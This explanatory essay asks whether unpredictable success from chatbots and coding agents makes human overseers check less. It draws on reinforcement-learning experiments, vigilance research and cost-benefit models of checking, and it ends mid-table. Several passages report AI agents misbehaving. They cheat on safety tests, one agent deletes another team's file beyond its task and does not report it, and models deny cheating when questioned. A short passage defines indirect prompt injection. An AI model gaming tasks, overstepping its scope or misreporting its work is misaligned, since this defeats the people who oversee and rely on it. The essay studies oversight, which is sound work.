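# Does intermittent success from AI assistants make human overseers less vigilant?

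## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

AI assistants are programs built on large language models that write text or computer code on request. A chatbot replies in conversation, while a coding agent edits the files of a software project, runs commands and returns finished work. Both are right often enough that people rely on them daily, but users can't predict when they will be wrong. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, compares long sessions with a coding agent to playing a slot machine, and other developers have made similar comparisons.

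The question matters for safety because policymakers and AI companies rely on a "human in the loop", an overseer who reviews or approves what the software does before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the overseer of an AI assistant is usually also its user, so the person who wanted the work done has to judge whether it is safe and correct. If intermittent success makes that person less vigilant, human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

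### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer's app drops the last row whenever a customer exports a spreadsheet. The programmer describes the problem to a coding agent, which searches the project, edits two files, runs the tests, perhaps stops to ask permission for a command, and returns the changed lines with a short summary. The wait can be long. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task in the firm's main set of benchmarks. The programmer then checks the work, and might read every changed line, export a spreadsheet and count the rows, or just skim the summary. If not satisfied, the programmer asks again, with a better description or only "still broken". Otherwise, the programmer accepts the change.

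A writer working with a chatbot goes through the same cycle faster. The writer asks for two hundred words on the history of a local bridge and seconds later has a fluent paragraph with an opening date, an engineer's name and a quotation. The writer can check these details or read only for tone, and then either puts the paragraph in the article or asks for another.

The person overseeing an assistant does two things, and different outcomes reward each. *Asking* means sending the assistant a request or letting it carry on. *Checking* means examining its output or proposed action for faults before accepting it. (Typing "are you sure?" into the chat counts as asking, since the person has examined nothing.) A working export rewards the programmer for asking, but the ten minutes spent reading the changed lines bring only some peace of mind and perhaps a better knowledge of the code. The reward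 for checking comes when it finds a fault, such as a false date caught before an article goes to print.

Suppose an assistant gets nineteen requests in twenty right. Asking is then rewarded nineteen times in twenty, while checking is rewarded at most once, by catching the one error. As the assistant improves, asking is rewarded more often and checking less often. So anyone who says that using AI is like gambling needs to say whether they mean asking or checking.

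### How often the output is good

Late-2026 models can settle famous open problems in mathematics, so it is fair to wonder whether "intermittent success" still describes them. By *intermittent success* I mean nothing exotic

, only a run of good and bad outputs whose order the user can't predict. On that definition it does.

The clearest case is coding. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition built a test, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, of whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 uses hard issues from real open-source projects and grades each patch against tests the agent hasn't seen and a maintainer's rubric covering correctness, side effects, style and local conventions. On version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic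 releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, takes these figures from Anthropic's launch comparison and notes that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon. Even the best model fails about half the time. Everyday requests are presumably easier, so a typical user will see a higher success rate.

The success rate also depends on the task. On another coding test, FrontierSWE v2, the same three models scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning general intelligence whose ability is uneven across tasks.

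Models also differ in how often they answer factual questions correctly and how often they admit that they don't know. In a September 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, answering 67% of questions correctly. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

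The writer with the bridge might be using either of two chatbots that each get 60 questions in 100 right. Of the other 40, the first chatbot, with a rate of 50%, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. The second, with a rate of 4%, answers one or two wrongly and declines about 38. Although both give the same number of right answers, a quarter of the answers from the first are false.

Agents can also cheat, which here means satisfying a task's scoring without doing the job properly, or doing something off-limits to complete it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds Claude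 Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but far too small to explain the gap between the Claude models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The ranking of models changes with the hazard being tested. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the material an agent reads are meant to take control of it. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test. A user who has learned how far to trust a model in one respect therefore still knows little about how far to trust it in others.

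### Visible and silent faults

A *visible fault*, such as a failed test or an app crash, shows up without anyone looking for it, while a *silent fault* stays hidden until someone looks. For example, in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

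Questioning the agent afterwards may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute had to check the record instead, using an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions for steps outside the permitted scope. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases.

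Whether a fault is silent depends partly on what tools the user has for detecting it. If the programmer adds a test that counts exported rows, the missing row becomes a visible fault. But tests don't catch every problem. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluator METR, compared automated test results with the judgement of project maintainers and found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed. Those patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the share may well be lower today. The writer has no test suite, so nearly every false date is silent. Thomas describes programmers who learn only weeks or months later whether the code was any good.

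Silent faults also distort the rewards of using an assistant. Suppose that of 100 outputs, 50 are good, 25 have visible faults and 25 have silent ones. A programmer who never checks will experience 75 successes. The 25 silent faults reinforce the habit of asking the assistant just as good work would, at least until their consequences appear.

### Terms from the study of learning

*Reinforcement* occurs when a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. For example, when an agent fixes a programmer's broken export, the programmer takes the next bug to the agent too. A *schedule of reinforcement* is the rule that determines which instances of a behaviour earn a reward. Four schedules matter here.

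- On a *continuous* schedule every response earns one: each request brings a working fix.
- On a *fixed-ratio* schedule the reward comes after a set number of responses. If exactly every third request worked, the programmer would know after two failures that the next would succeed. No real assistant behaves like this, but the case shows that success can be intermittent and still predictable.
- On a *variable-ratio* schedule the number varies around an average. The writer gets a usable paragraph on the first request, then on the fourth, then on the second.
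- A *random-ratio* schedule is a variable-ratio schedule with the same chance of reward on every response. With a chance *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* requests, and the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.5 the programmer waits two requests on average and meets a run of five failures about once in 32 tries.

A slot machine follows the random-ratio rule, so past losses carry no information about the next pull. An AI assistant fits this rule only loosely, because a failure suggests that the task is hard for it. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks are easy for the assistant, which gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Half of all first requests succeed. After a failure, though, there is a 90% chance that the task is a hard one, and a second attempt at the same task succeeds only 18% of the time. The programmer can also reword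 the request, whereas a gambler cannot influence the reels.

*Extinction* is the decline of a behaviour once the rewards stop. For example, an update breaks a programmer's agent on one project, and the programmer's requests there tail off over the following week. The *partial reinforcement extinction effect* is the finding that behaviour lasts longer after rewards stop if they came only some of the time. A writer used to mixed results from a chatbot might keep asking through a run of failures that would soon put off a writer whose chatbot had never failed before.

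### Terms from the study of monitoring

*Vigilance* is sustained readiness to notice rare faults, and the *vigilance decrement* is its decline as a person continues a task. A programmer who reads the first code change of the afternoon closely but pays little attention to the fortieth is showing this decrement.

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its fault rate and the stakes warrant, and so missing faults. For example, after thirty clean changes from an assistant, a programmer skims the thirty-first, which touches the payment code, and misses an error. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself, as when a writer takes a bridge's opening date from a chatbot without checking the town archive. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is on a given task. A writer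 with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's commas but look up its dates.

Two rates make these ideas measurable. The *fault rate* is the share of outputs or actions that contain a fault, and the *catch rate* is the share of those faults that the overseer finds. The share of outputs that are faulty and get past the overseer is the fault rate times (1 − catch rate). If 10% of outputs contain a fault and the overseer catches 80% of them, that share is 2%. It is also 2% if only 2% of outputs contain a fault and the overseer catches none.

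The fault rate may also vary over time. Under *constant reliability* it stays the same, say one faulty change in ten every week. Under *variable reliability* it goes up and down, say one in twenty on familiar code and one in three during a migration to a new system. Individual faults are unpredictable in both cases.

### Three claims in one comparison

The slot-machine hypothesis packs together three claims about what unpredictable success does to people:

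1. It makes them keep asking.
2. It makes them trust the assistant too much.
3. It makes them check its work less.

Heavy use can't establish the first claim, because people would also use a reliable assistant heavily. A test of the claim has to keep the average success rate fixed and vary only whether users can tell beforehand which requests will succeed. If users who can tell make just as many requests, and take just as long to give up once the successes stop, then unpredictability has no effect and the claim fails.

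Testing the second claim requires comparing users' trust with the assistant's actual reliability. A researcher could ask users how many of the next twenty outputs will be sound, then count how many are. Estimates at or below the true number would be evidence against the claim. So would estimates that are just as inflated among users whose assistant fails equally often but in predictable places. Unpredictable failures could even make users trust the assistant less than its reliability warrants.

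The third claim needs a baseline for "less". People who check a good assistant less than a bad one may be spending their time sensibly. A fair comparison keeps the fault rate and the stakes the same and changes only how the faults are distributed. For instance, one group could face faults scattered across all tasks, while another faces faults confined to one recognisable kind of task. If the first group checks as often as the second and catches as large a share of the faults, that would count against the claim.

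Poor checking also has rival explanations. Mitchell and colleagues blame the volume of material, repeated requests for approval, badly designed interfaces and the loss of skill that comes with long use. None of these requires success to be unpredictable, and an assistant that failed once in a thousand requests could produce them all. Evidence that overseers check badly is therefore a reason to worry about oversight, whether or not unpredictable success is a cause.

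One of the three claims can be true while another is false. A programmer can keep sending requests until two in the morning and still distrust the output enough to read every changed line. A writer who knows the chatbot is unreliable may skip the check because the article is due at five.

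## What theory predicts for asking and for checking

Two accounts of behaviour give predictions relevant to the slot-machine hypothesis. According to the reinforcement account, people repeat actions that have been rewarded before. According to the cost-benefit account, they weigh an action's drawbacks against its likely benefits. The predictions match in many everyday cases but differ when faults are rare and very serious.

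Both accounts use the fault rate, *p*, and the chance, *d*, that a check finds a fault when one exists. To keep the calculations simple, we assume that every fault is silent.

### The reinforcement account

If a fraction *p* of outputs are faulty, a user needs on average 1/(1 − *p*) requests to get a good one, or 1.25 at a fault rate of 20%. If a check catches a faulty output with probability *d*, a user needs on average 1/(*p*·*d*) checks to find one fault. With *d* at 0.7, that is about 7 checks at a fault rate of 20% and 71 at 2%. As assistants improve, requests therefore come closer to being rewarded every time (continuous reward), and checks come closer to never being rewarded (extinction).

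The partial reinforcement extinction effect complicates this, because irregular rewards make behaviour more persistent. Users of a nearly perfect assistant should therefore give up asking sooner when it breaks than users of a mediocre one, and the slot-machine comparison would suit asking less well as assistants improve. The same effect should also keep people checking for a while. A programmer who learned the trade with an assistant that failed one time in three will have found faults irregularly, and should go on checking long after faults stop turning up. A programmer who started with a much better assistant may never pick up the habit. On the cost-benefit account, these two programmers should check equally often if they agree about the fault rate and the stakes.

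Learning from experience can also produce behaviour that looks like complacency, even when people aren't weighing whether checking is worthwhile. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple connected units that simulates an operator. The simulation reproduced several laboratory findings, including Raja Parasuraman's 1993 finding that people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stays constant than when it varies. Such learning would therefore be enough to explain these findings, though people may arrive at the same behaviour another way.

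### The cost-benefit account

Engineers have long treated the amount of monitoring as something to optimize. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gave a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between checks of a process. Each check lets the supervisor reset the controls, and the procedure estimates in advance the likely value of doing so.

A simpler rule is enough for deciding when to check an assistant's output. Let *L* be the minutes lost to a missed fault and *c* the minutes a check takes. A check saves *p*·*d*·*L* minutes on average, so it is worth doing when *p*·*d*·*L* is greater than *c*.

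Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 70% of faults, and a missed fault takes 200 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time overall when the fault rate is above about 3.6%. At a 20% fault rate, each check saves an average of 28 minutes of repair, so the programmer should check everything. In 100 outputs, the programmer would find 14 of the 20 faults and miss 6. At a 2% fault rate, checking all 100 outputs would take 500 minutes and save 280, so the programmer should check nothing, and 2 faults would remain. Compared with the 20% case, vigilance has fallen to zero, but the finished work contains a third as many faults.

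However, the number of missed faults can rise as the assistant improves. At a fault rate of 4%, the programmer still checks, and 1.2 faults per hundred outputs get through. At 3%, the programmer stops checking, and 3 get through. The total time taken by checks and missed faults still drops from 740 minutes to 600, so the better assistant is worth having, but anyone who sees only the finished work will see more faults.

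That jump appears because the rule allows only a full check or none. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who can choose how long to check. In his main example, a fault that is present takes 5 minutes to find on average, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed fault is as bad as losing 600 minutes. The best check lasts about 16 minutes when the fault rate is 20% and about 4 minutes when it is 2%. Below 0.85%, it is best not to check at all. Above that threshold, a better assistant saves the worker time, but the share of all outputs that contain a missed fault stays at 0.85%.

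Some tasks take much more effort to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. In the programmer's example, a one-minute check would be worthwhile at any fault rate above 0.7%, but an hour-long check only above 43%.

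This makes complacency hard to prove. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes an objection from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the cause may be poor system design. They argue that operators are complacent only if they look less often than a well-informed operator would, so an observer has to work out that rate first. A missed fault is not enough evidence by itself. Neither programmer is complacent, although the one who checks every output at a fault rate of 20% still misses six faults and the one who skips every check at 2% misses all of them.

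Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to do that calculation for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks at once, one of them automated. They applied their model to existing data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. Those people became more efficient over time, though, which does not fit growing complacency. In this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the rule above it depends on the fault rate. Whether an observer judges someone complacent can therefore depend on which model of good monitoring the observer uses.

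### Rare, severe faults

Now suppose that only one output in a thousand contains a fault, but that a missed fault wastes 20,000 minutes, or about eight working weeks. The fault might be a change to payment code that corrupts customers' balances. A check saves 14 minutes on average and still takes 5, so the programmer should check every output. But only about one check in 1,430 will find a fault, or one in roughly three working weeks of doing nothing but checking. About half of programmers who made a thousand such checks would find nothing.

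| Fault rate | Loss from a missed fault | Requests per good output | Checks per fault found | Average saving from a 5-minute check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 minutes | 1.25 | 7 | 28 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 200 minutes | 1.02 | 71 | 2.8 minutes | No |
| 0.1% | 20,000 minutes | 1.001 | 1,430 | 14 minutes | Yes |

Both accounts predict less checking as the fault rate falls from 20% to 2%. When the fault rate is 0.1% but a missed fault causes a severe loss, the cost-benefit account predicts that a well-informed overseer checks everything, while the reinforcement account predicts that checking eventually stops. This case matters most for oversight, because a person who approves an agent's actions is there largely to stop rare disasters.

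This case is also hard to study. In laboratory vigilance research, according to Grier (2003), the signals people have to detect typically make up 2% to 5% of events, although the share in real work may be lower. A fault rate of 0.1% is one-twentieth of the bottom of that range. People also tend to be less willing to report a signal when signals are rare, which would lower *d*. In the payment example, a check is no longer worth five minutes once *d* falls below 25%, so even on the cost-benefit account, an overseer whose attention has faded that far would be right to stop checking.

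Raising the stakes without changing how often checks find anything is one way to tell the accounts apart. If a programmer moves to payment code and learns that faults there cost a hundred times as much, the cost-benefit account predicts more checking the same day, while the reinforcement account predicts no change until a check finds something. Self-reports favour the cost-benefit account. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also described paying less attention without noticing it at the time, so they could not have weighed the consequences of that lapse.

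The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to verify, and an institution with its own stake in the result. In the paper's main illustration, the worker loses 6 units from a failure and the institution loses 12. In this model, workers who are poor at spotting errors can rationally delegate too much and verify too little from the institution's point of view. This can happen even when the AI raises the basic success rate and nobody is mistaken about it.

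Likewise, in the payment example, if the programmer expects to bear less than about 36% of the 20,000-minute loss, a five-minute check takes more of the programmer's time than it saves on average. Both accounts then predict that the programmer won't check, though everyone else would want the check done.

### Is finding a fault rewarding?

The reinforcement account assumes that finding a fault rewards the person who finds it. This is plausible for a baggage screener, whose job is to find things, but less so for a programmer at the end of the day with a fix that seems to work. Finding a fault means another half hour of work for the programmer, so it may well discourage future checking.

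The reward for checking may instead be a clean result, because it lets the programmer close the ticket. In that case programmers would keep checking as assistants improve, but in whatever way is quickest and least likely to reveal a problem. That would fit Mitchell and colleagues' report that experienced developers overseeing coding agents assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests and treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. A desire to save time would explain those shortcuts equally well.

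There is little direct evidence on this. Hogan, Bell and Olson (2009), in *A Preliminary Investigation of the Reinforcement Function of Signal Detections*, ran a small experiment with a simulated baggage-screening task. They planted signals at irregular intervals averaging six minutes in some conditions and planted none in others. How often people searched depended on the schedule of signals, not on whether they were watching a dial or X-ray images of bags. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that detections reinforce searching. But someone judging whether searching was worth the effort would also search less where nothing ever turned up. A screener also has less reason than a tired programmer to hope to find nothing.

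Finding a single fault can also change behaviour. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify more. Either account could explain this, since the discovery might have rewarded looking closely or just raised the participant's estimate of the fault rate. Telling readers about a fault that a colleague found would be a better test, because it should raise their estimate of the fault rate without rewarding any check they made themselves.

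### Do users know the fault rate?

To follow the cost-benefit rule, users need to know roughly what the fault rate is, and silent faults make it hard to estimate. Thomas describes vibe coding as producing large quantities of AI-generated code, often with the intention that no human will read it. Someone who works this way can learn the fault rate only by waiting for the code to fail.

Users who check carefully at first can still wrongly conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. In the ordinary example, where a missed fault loses 200 minutes, suppose the true fault rate is 6%. Checking is worthwhile because each check takes 5 minutes and saves 8.4 on average. Yet about 42% of users would find nothing in their first twenty checks. Those who then stop checking won't discover their mistake until a missed fault does damage.

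Lijo calculates how many clean audits would justify stopping with 95% confidence. The number is roughly three divided by the fault rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. That is about 84 outputs in the ordinary example and 8,400 in the payment example. Both figures assume audits that catch every fault, which a check with *d* at 0.7 does not. Few people will read 8,400 outputs closely before deciding whether to stop checking. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users instead treat a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

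In Lijo's model, a worker loses more time by trusting the assistant too much than by trusting it too little. A worker who believes the fault rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed faults are counted. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. The model links two claims in the slot-machine hypothesis, because a person who trusts the assistant too much will check too little even when following the cost-benefit rule exactly.

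Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked figures in AI-written briefs. The prompt gave it the cost of a check and of a missed error. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer knew this, no errors got through. When Lijo falsely told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may follow such arithmetic less closely, so the result is better as an illustration of the cost-benefit account than as evidence that the account describes human behaviour.

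An average fault rate would not be enough to determine how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. Such gaps probably arise because some systems' faults are easier to predict.

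The slot-machine hypothesis is about whether users can predict which outputs will be faulty. Suppose an assistant has an average fault rate of 2% and a missed fault wastes 200 minutes, so checking every output takes more time than it saves. Suppose also that one output in ten touches the payment code, and that 11% of those are faulty, against 1% of the rest. The average is still 2%, but checking a payment change saves about 15 minutes on average and finds a fault once in 13 tries, compared with once in 71 if faults were spread evenly. Both accounts predict that the programmer will check payment changes much more readily than if the same faults could turn up anywhere.

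The prediction can reverse with a worse assistant. If 20% of outputs are faulty and the faults could be anywhere, the programmer has to check everything, but if nearly all the faults fall in one recognisable kind of task, the programmer can leave the rest unchecked. On the cost-benefit account, unpredictability reduces checking when the average fault rate is too low to justify checking everything, and can increase it when the rate is higher.

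### Is a reworded request the same response?

Schedules of reinforcement apply to repetitions of one response. Pulls of a slot machine's lever are all much alike, but requests to an assistant differ. Typing "Still broken" is much like pulling the lever again, while a request that adds the error message and the customer's spreadsheet is more likely to work than the one before it. If it does work, the success rewards describing the problem well as much as it rewards asking.

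How users group their requests also matters. Suppose a programmer uses the earlier assistant, which succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the programmer can't tell the two kinds apart, rewards arrive in no obvious order. If they can, reward is nearly continuous for easy requests and very rare for hard ones, and they should learn a different habit for each.

Even repeating a request unchanged can make sense. In that example, the same request has an 18% chance of success after one failure. Suppose the programmer could do the task by hand in 30 minutes, and each request takes 5 minutes of waiting and reading. A second request saves 5.4 minutes of manual work on average, slightly more than it takes. A third would save only 3.3, so the programmer should ask twice and then do the job by hand. If a request takes only half a minute, asking again always saves time on average, because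 the chance of success never falls below 10%.

A programmer who types "still broken" for the tenth time may therefore be acting out of habit or reasonably judging that another try is worthwhile, and researchers can't tell which by counting requests. A better test is to tell the programmer, credibly, that the assistant cannot do the task. Someone judging whether another try is worthwhile would stop at once, while someone acting on an intermittently rewarded habit might continue for a while.

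## Experiments on unpredictable reward and persistence

To test the partial reinforcement extinction effect, psychologists reward a simple action such as pulling a lever, stop the rewards without saying so, and count the pulls that follow. The effect usually appears, which fits the slot-machine hypothesis. But most of these experiments changed both how often rewards came and how predictable they were, so it is unclear whether unpredictability causes the effect.

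### Steady responding

B. F. Skinner began rationing rewards around 1930 because he was running out of food pellets one Saturday afternoon. Until then, his rats had earned a pellet for every press or for none. In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) studied 15 kinds of schedule, mostly with pigeons, and recorded about 250 million responses. On a fixed ratio, an animal typically pauses after each reward and then responds quickly until the next. On a variable ratio, any response might earn the reward, and the animal keeps responding quickly with little pause. Macmillan's textbook page *Partial reinforcement in daily life* gives slot-machine play as the human example.

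A steadier rhythm does not necessarily mean more persistence. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O’Malley and Tunney, 2016) cites an animal study that found no difference in persistence between fixed, variable and random ratios. It also cites more recent work suggesting that random ratios produce more persistence than fixed ones, particularly when rewards are very rare. These comparisons come closest to a fair test of whether unpredictability keeps people asking, but their results are mixed, and findings about very rare rewards may not apply to AI assistants, which succeed often.

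### After the rewards stop

In the 1950s the psychologists Lewis and Duncan used a modified slot machine to run several experiments on people. *The Effect of Contingency on Expectation of Reward in Selective Learning* (Gore, 1966) describes one in which players put a metal disk in a slot and pulled a lever. Some won on all of the first eight plays, and others won on a quarter of them. After that nobody won, and players could quit whenever they liked. Those who had won a quarter of the time kept playing longer. The same difference appeared among people who had only watched someone else play, as long as they received disks themselves.

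Lewis and Duncan also tried five reward rates, from 0% to 100% of nine plays. Van Fleet (1963) reports in *Resistance to extinction and rate of lever-pulling in human subjects* that players who had won every time gave up soonest, and that persistence was also slightly lower among those who had never won. Van Fleet cites the psychologists Grant and Schipper's explanation that players need some wins to learn that pulling the lever is worthwhile, but frequent wins make it easier to notice when the wins have stopped.

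Players in these experiments rated how strongly they expected to win the next play, on a scale from 1 to 6. Those who had won most often gave the highest ratings. The most persistent players had won only intermittently, and therefore started the losing run with modest expectations. This suggests that the habit of asking an AI assistant may not grow together with excessive trust in it. However, the intermittent winners were slower than the frequent winners to lower their expectations once the wins stopped.

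James and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test with 122 people and a simulated three-reel machine that paid out on either 30% or 70% of plays. A losing play cost 3p, a win brought 20p on average, and players could skip any turn. Once a player had built up £10, the machine stopped paying for the last 50 turns. The paper's regression implies that a typical player from the 30% machine gambled on 19 of those turns if the pause between plays was short and 26 if it was long. A typical player from the 70% machine gambled on 8 with the short pause and 6 with the long one. The researchers excluded three players from the 30% group who quit almost at once, but three people are too few to explain the gap.

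While the wins lasted, players on the 70% machine gambled more often, but players on the machine that paid out less kept playing longer after the wins stopped.

Unpredictability can't explain that difference, because the 30% and 70% machines were equally hard to predict. On either one, a player who always guessed the likelier outcome would be right seven times in ten. But it took longer to notice that wins had stopped on the 30% machine. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes this explanation, in which someone who expects only occasional rewards needs more failures to conclude that they have ended. The figures from James and colleagues fit it fairly well. At the earlier win rates, the plays that the 30% groups made after the machine stopped paying and before giving up would have produced about six and eight wins, and those of the 70% groups about five and six. Much of the extra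 persistence may therefore be reasonable, because a loss on the 30% machine is weaker evidence that wins have ended.

### When partial reward weakens a habit

Field studies have generally not found that partial reward makes people work harder. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) cite a study of tree planters who were less productive when only some of their work earned a bonus, even when the average pay was higher.

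To find out why, Hochman and Erev had 24 students choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. They sized the rewards so that partial and continuous reward gave the same total. Partial reward made students choose the rewarded button more after the rewards ended, but it had reduced their use of that button during training by much more. In a second experiment, partial reward increased overall use of the rewarded button when the other button was poor and decreased it when the other button was good.

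This suggests that the effect of intermittent success on AI users should depend on what alternatives they have. A programmer who could fix the export by hand in half an hour should gradually go back to doing that, while someone who can't program is more likely to keep typing "still broken".

Behavioural momentum theory goes further against the slot-machine hypothesis. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare the rate of a behaviour to a moving body's velocity and its resistance to change to the body's mass. On this theory, a richer history of reward makes behaviour harder to disrupt. The apparent exception is that behaviour rewarded every time stops sooner when rewards end, which the theory attributes to how easily the change is noticed. Baum and Bell (2021), in *Resistance to extinction versus extinction as discrimination*, note that when training alternates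 between a rich and a lean schedule, each with its own signal, responding usually lasts longer in the formerly rich one, an observation that revived interest in the idea. If that carries over to software, a programmer who switches between a reliable assistant and an erratic one would keep relying on the reliable one for longer when both began to fail.

Whether partial reward slows extinction may depend on details of the training. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments in which mice learned signals for food. Partial reward did not slow extinction when the rate of food over time was held equal.

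### Rules and instructions

People also follow instructions and make up rules, which pigeons don't. In *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) tested five adults on two visits each. Only one of three buttons earned points. On one visit, every press of that button earned points, and on the other, a press earned points only after a varying interval that averaged ten seconds. After 20 minutes, the points stopped for 40 minutes.

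Four of the five people kept pressing the previously rewarded button longer after partial reward than after continuous reward. When the researchers counted presses of all three buttons, the difference disappeared for three people, while one persisted more after partial reward and another persisted more after continuous reward. Many participants kept pressing at least one of the buttons. In interviews afterwards, one said they had favoured a button because they liked its colour, and others described sequences they believed would earn points. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that people may also have kept pressing because they thought the experimenter expected it.

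Five participants provide only slim evidence, but the result suggests that users, unlike laboratory animals, can follow explicit rules about when to stop trying. A programmer might follow a rule such as "two attempts, then do it by hand", and a team could adopt that rule before anyone has formed a habit. A manager's quota for AI-generated code could have the opposite effect and keep people asking the assistant regardless of how often it has worked for them.

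### Near misses

A near miss on a slot machine is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage further play. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the evidence for this and found it weak. In one much-cited experiment, by Kassinove and Schare, players saw near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After both wins and near misses stopped, they played an average of 5.9, 10.3 or 6.7 more times, respectively. The spread within the 30% group was larger than its average, so a few unusually persistent players could have produced the peak. Ghezzi and colleagues tried three times to replicate this study and an older one. Near-miss frequency had an effect in only one attempt, and the most effective frequency was 66%.

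Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, did find that people played longer when near misses continued after the wins stopped. But in the first phase, all nine wins came right after one of the twelve near misses, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play, which is never true of a real slot machine.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran two experiments with eight pigeons. In one, the birds pecked slightly less with near misses than with other losses during extinction, the phase without wins. In the other, where losing reels lit up blue, they pecked slightly more with near misses. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers next recruited 296 students to play for small sums. Among the 178 who played long enough to reach extinction, near misses made no significant difference to how long they continued.

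In a further experiment, the researchers gave pigeons a signal that reliably predicted food. The birds clearly responded to the signal, but it did not prolong their pecking after the food stopped. The method behind the null result may therefore be poor at detecting this kind of influence. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* (2019), Pisklak also calls for replications with problem gamblers.

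For AI assistants, the flaw in Côté's experiment is more informative than the failed replications. A patch that passes nine tests out of ten is a near miss, but unlike a near miss in gambling, it often means that success is close. Pisklak and colleagues make the same contrast using basketball, where a novice can learn something useful for the next throw from a shot that hits the rim. Near misses probably do keep programmers asking the assistant to try again, because they often indicate real progress.

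### How closely an assistant resembles a slot machine

The first difference is the success rate. A mechanical three-reel machine pays on about 9% of plays, according to James and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which is about two attempts per success if we treat attempts as independent. The last column below shows how many failures in a row would be surprising (less than 5% likely if nothing had changed).

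| Setting | Chance of success | Tries per success | Surprising run of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical slot machine | 9% | 11 | 32 |
| Leaner machine in James and colleagues | 30% | 3.3 | 9 |
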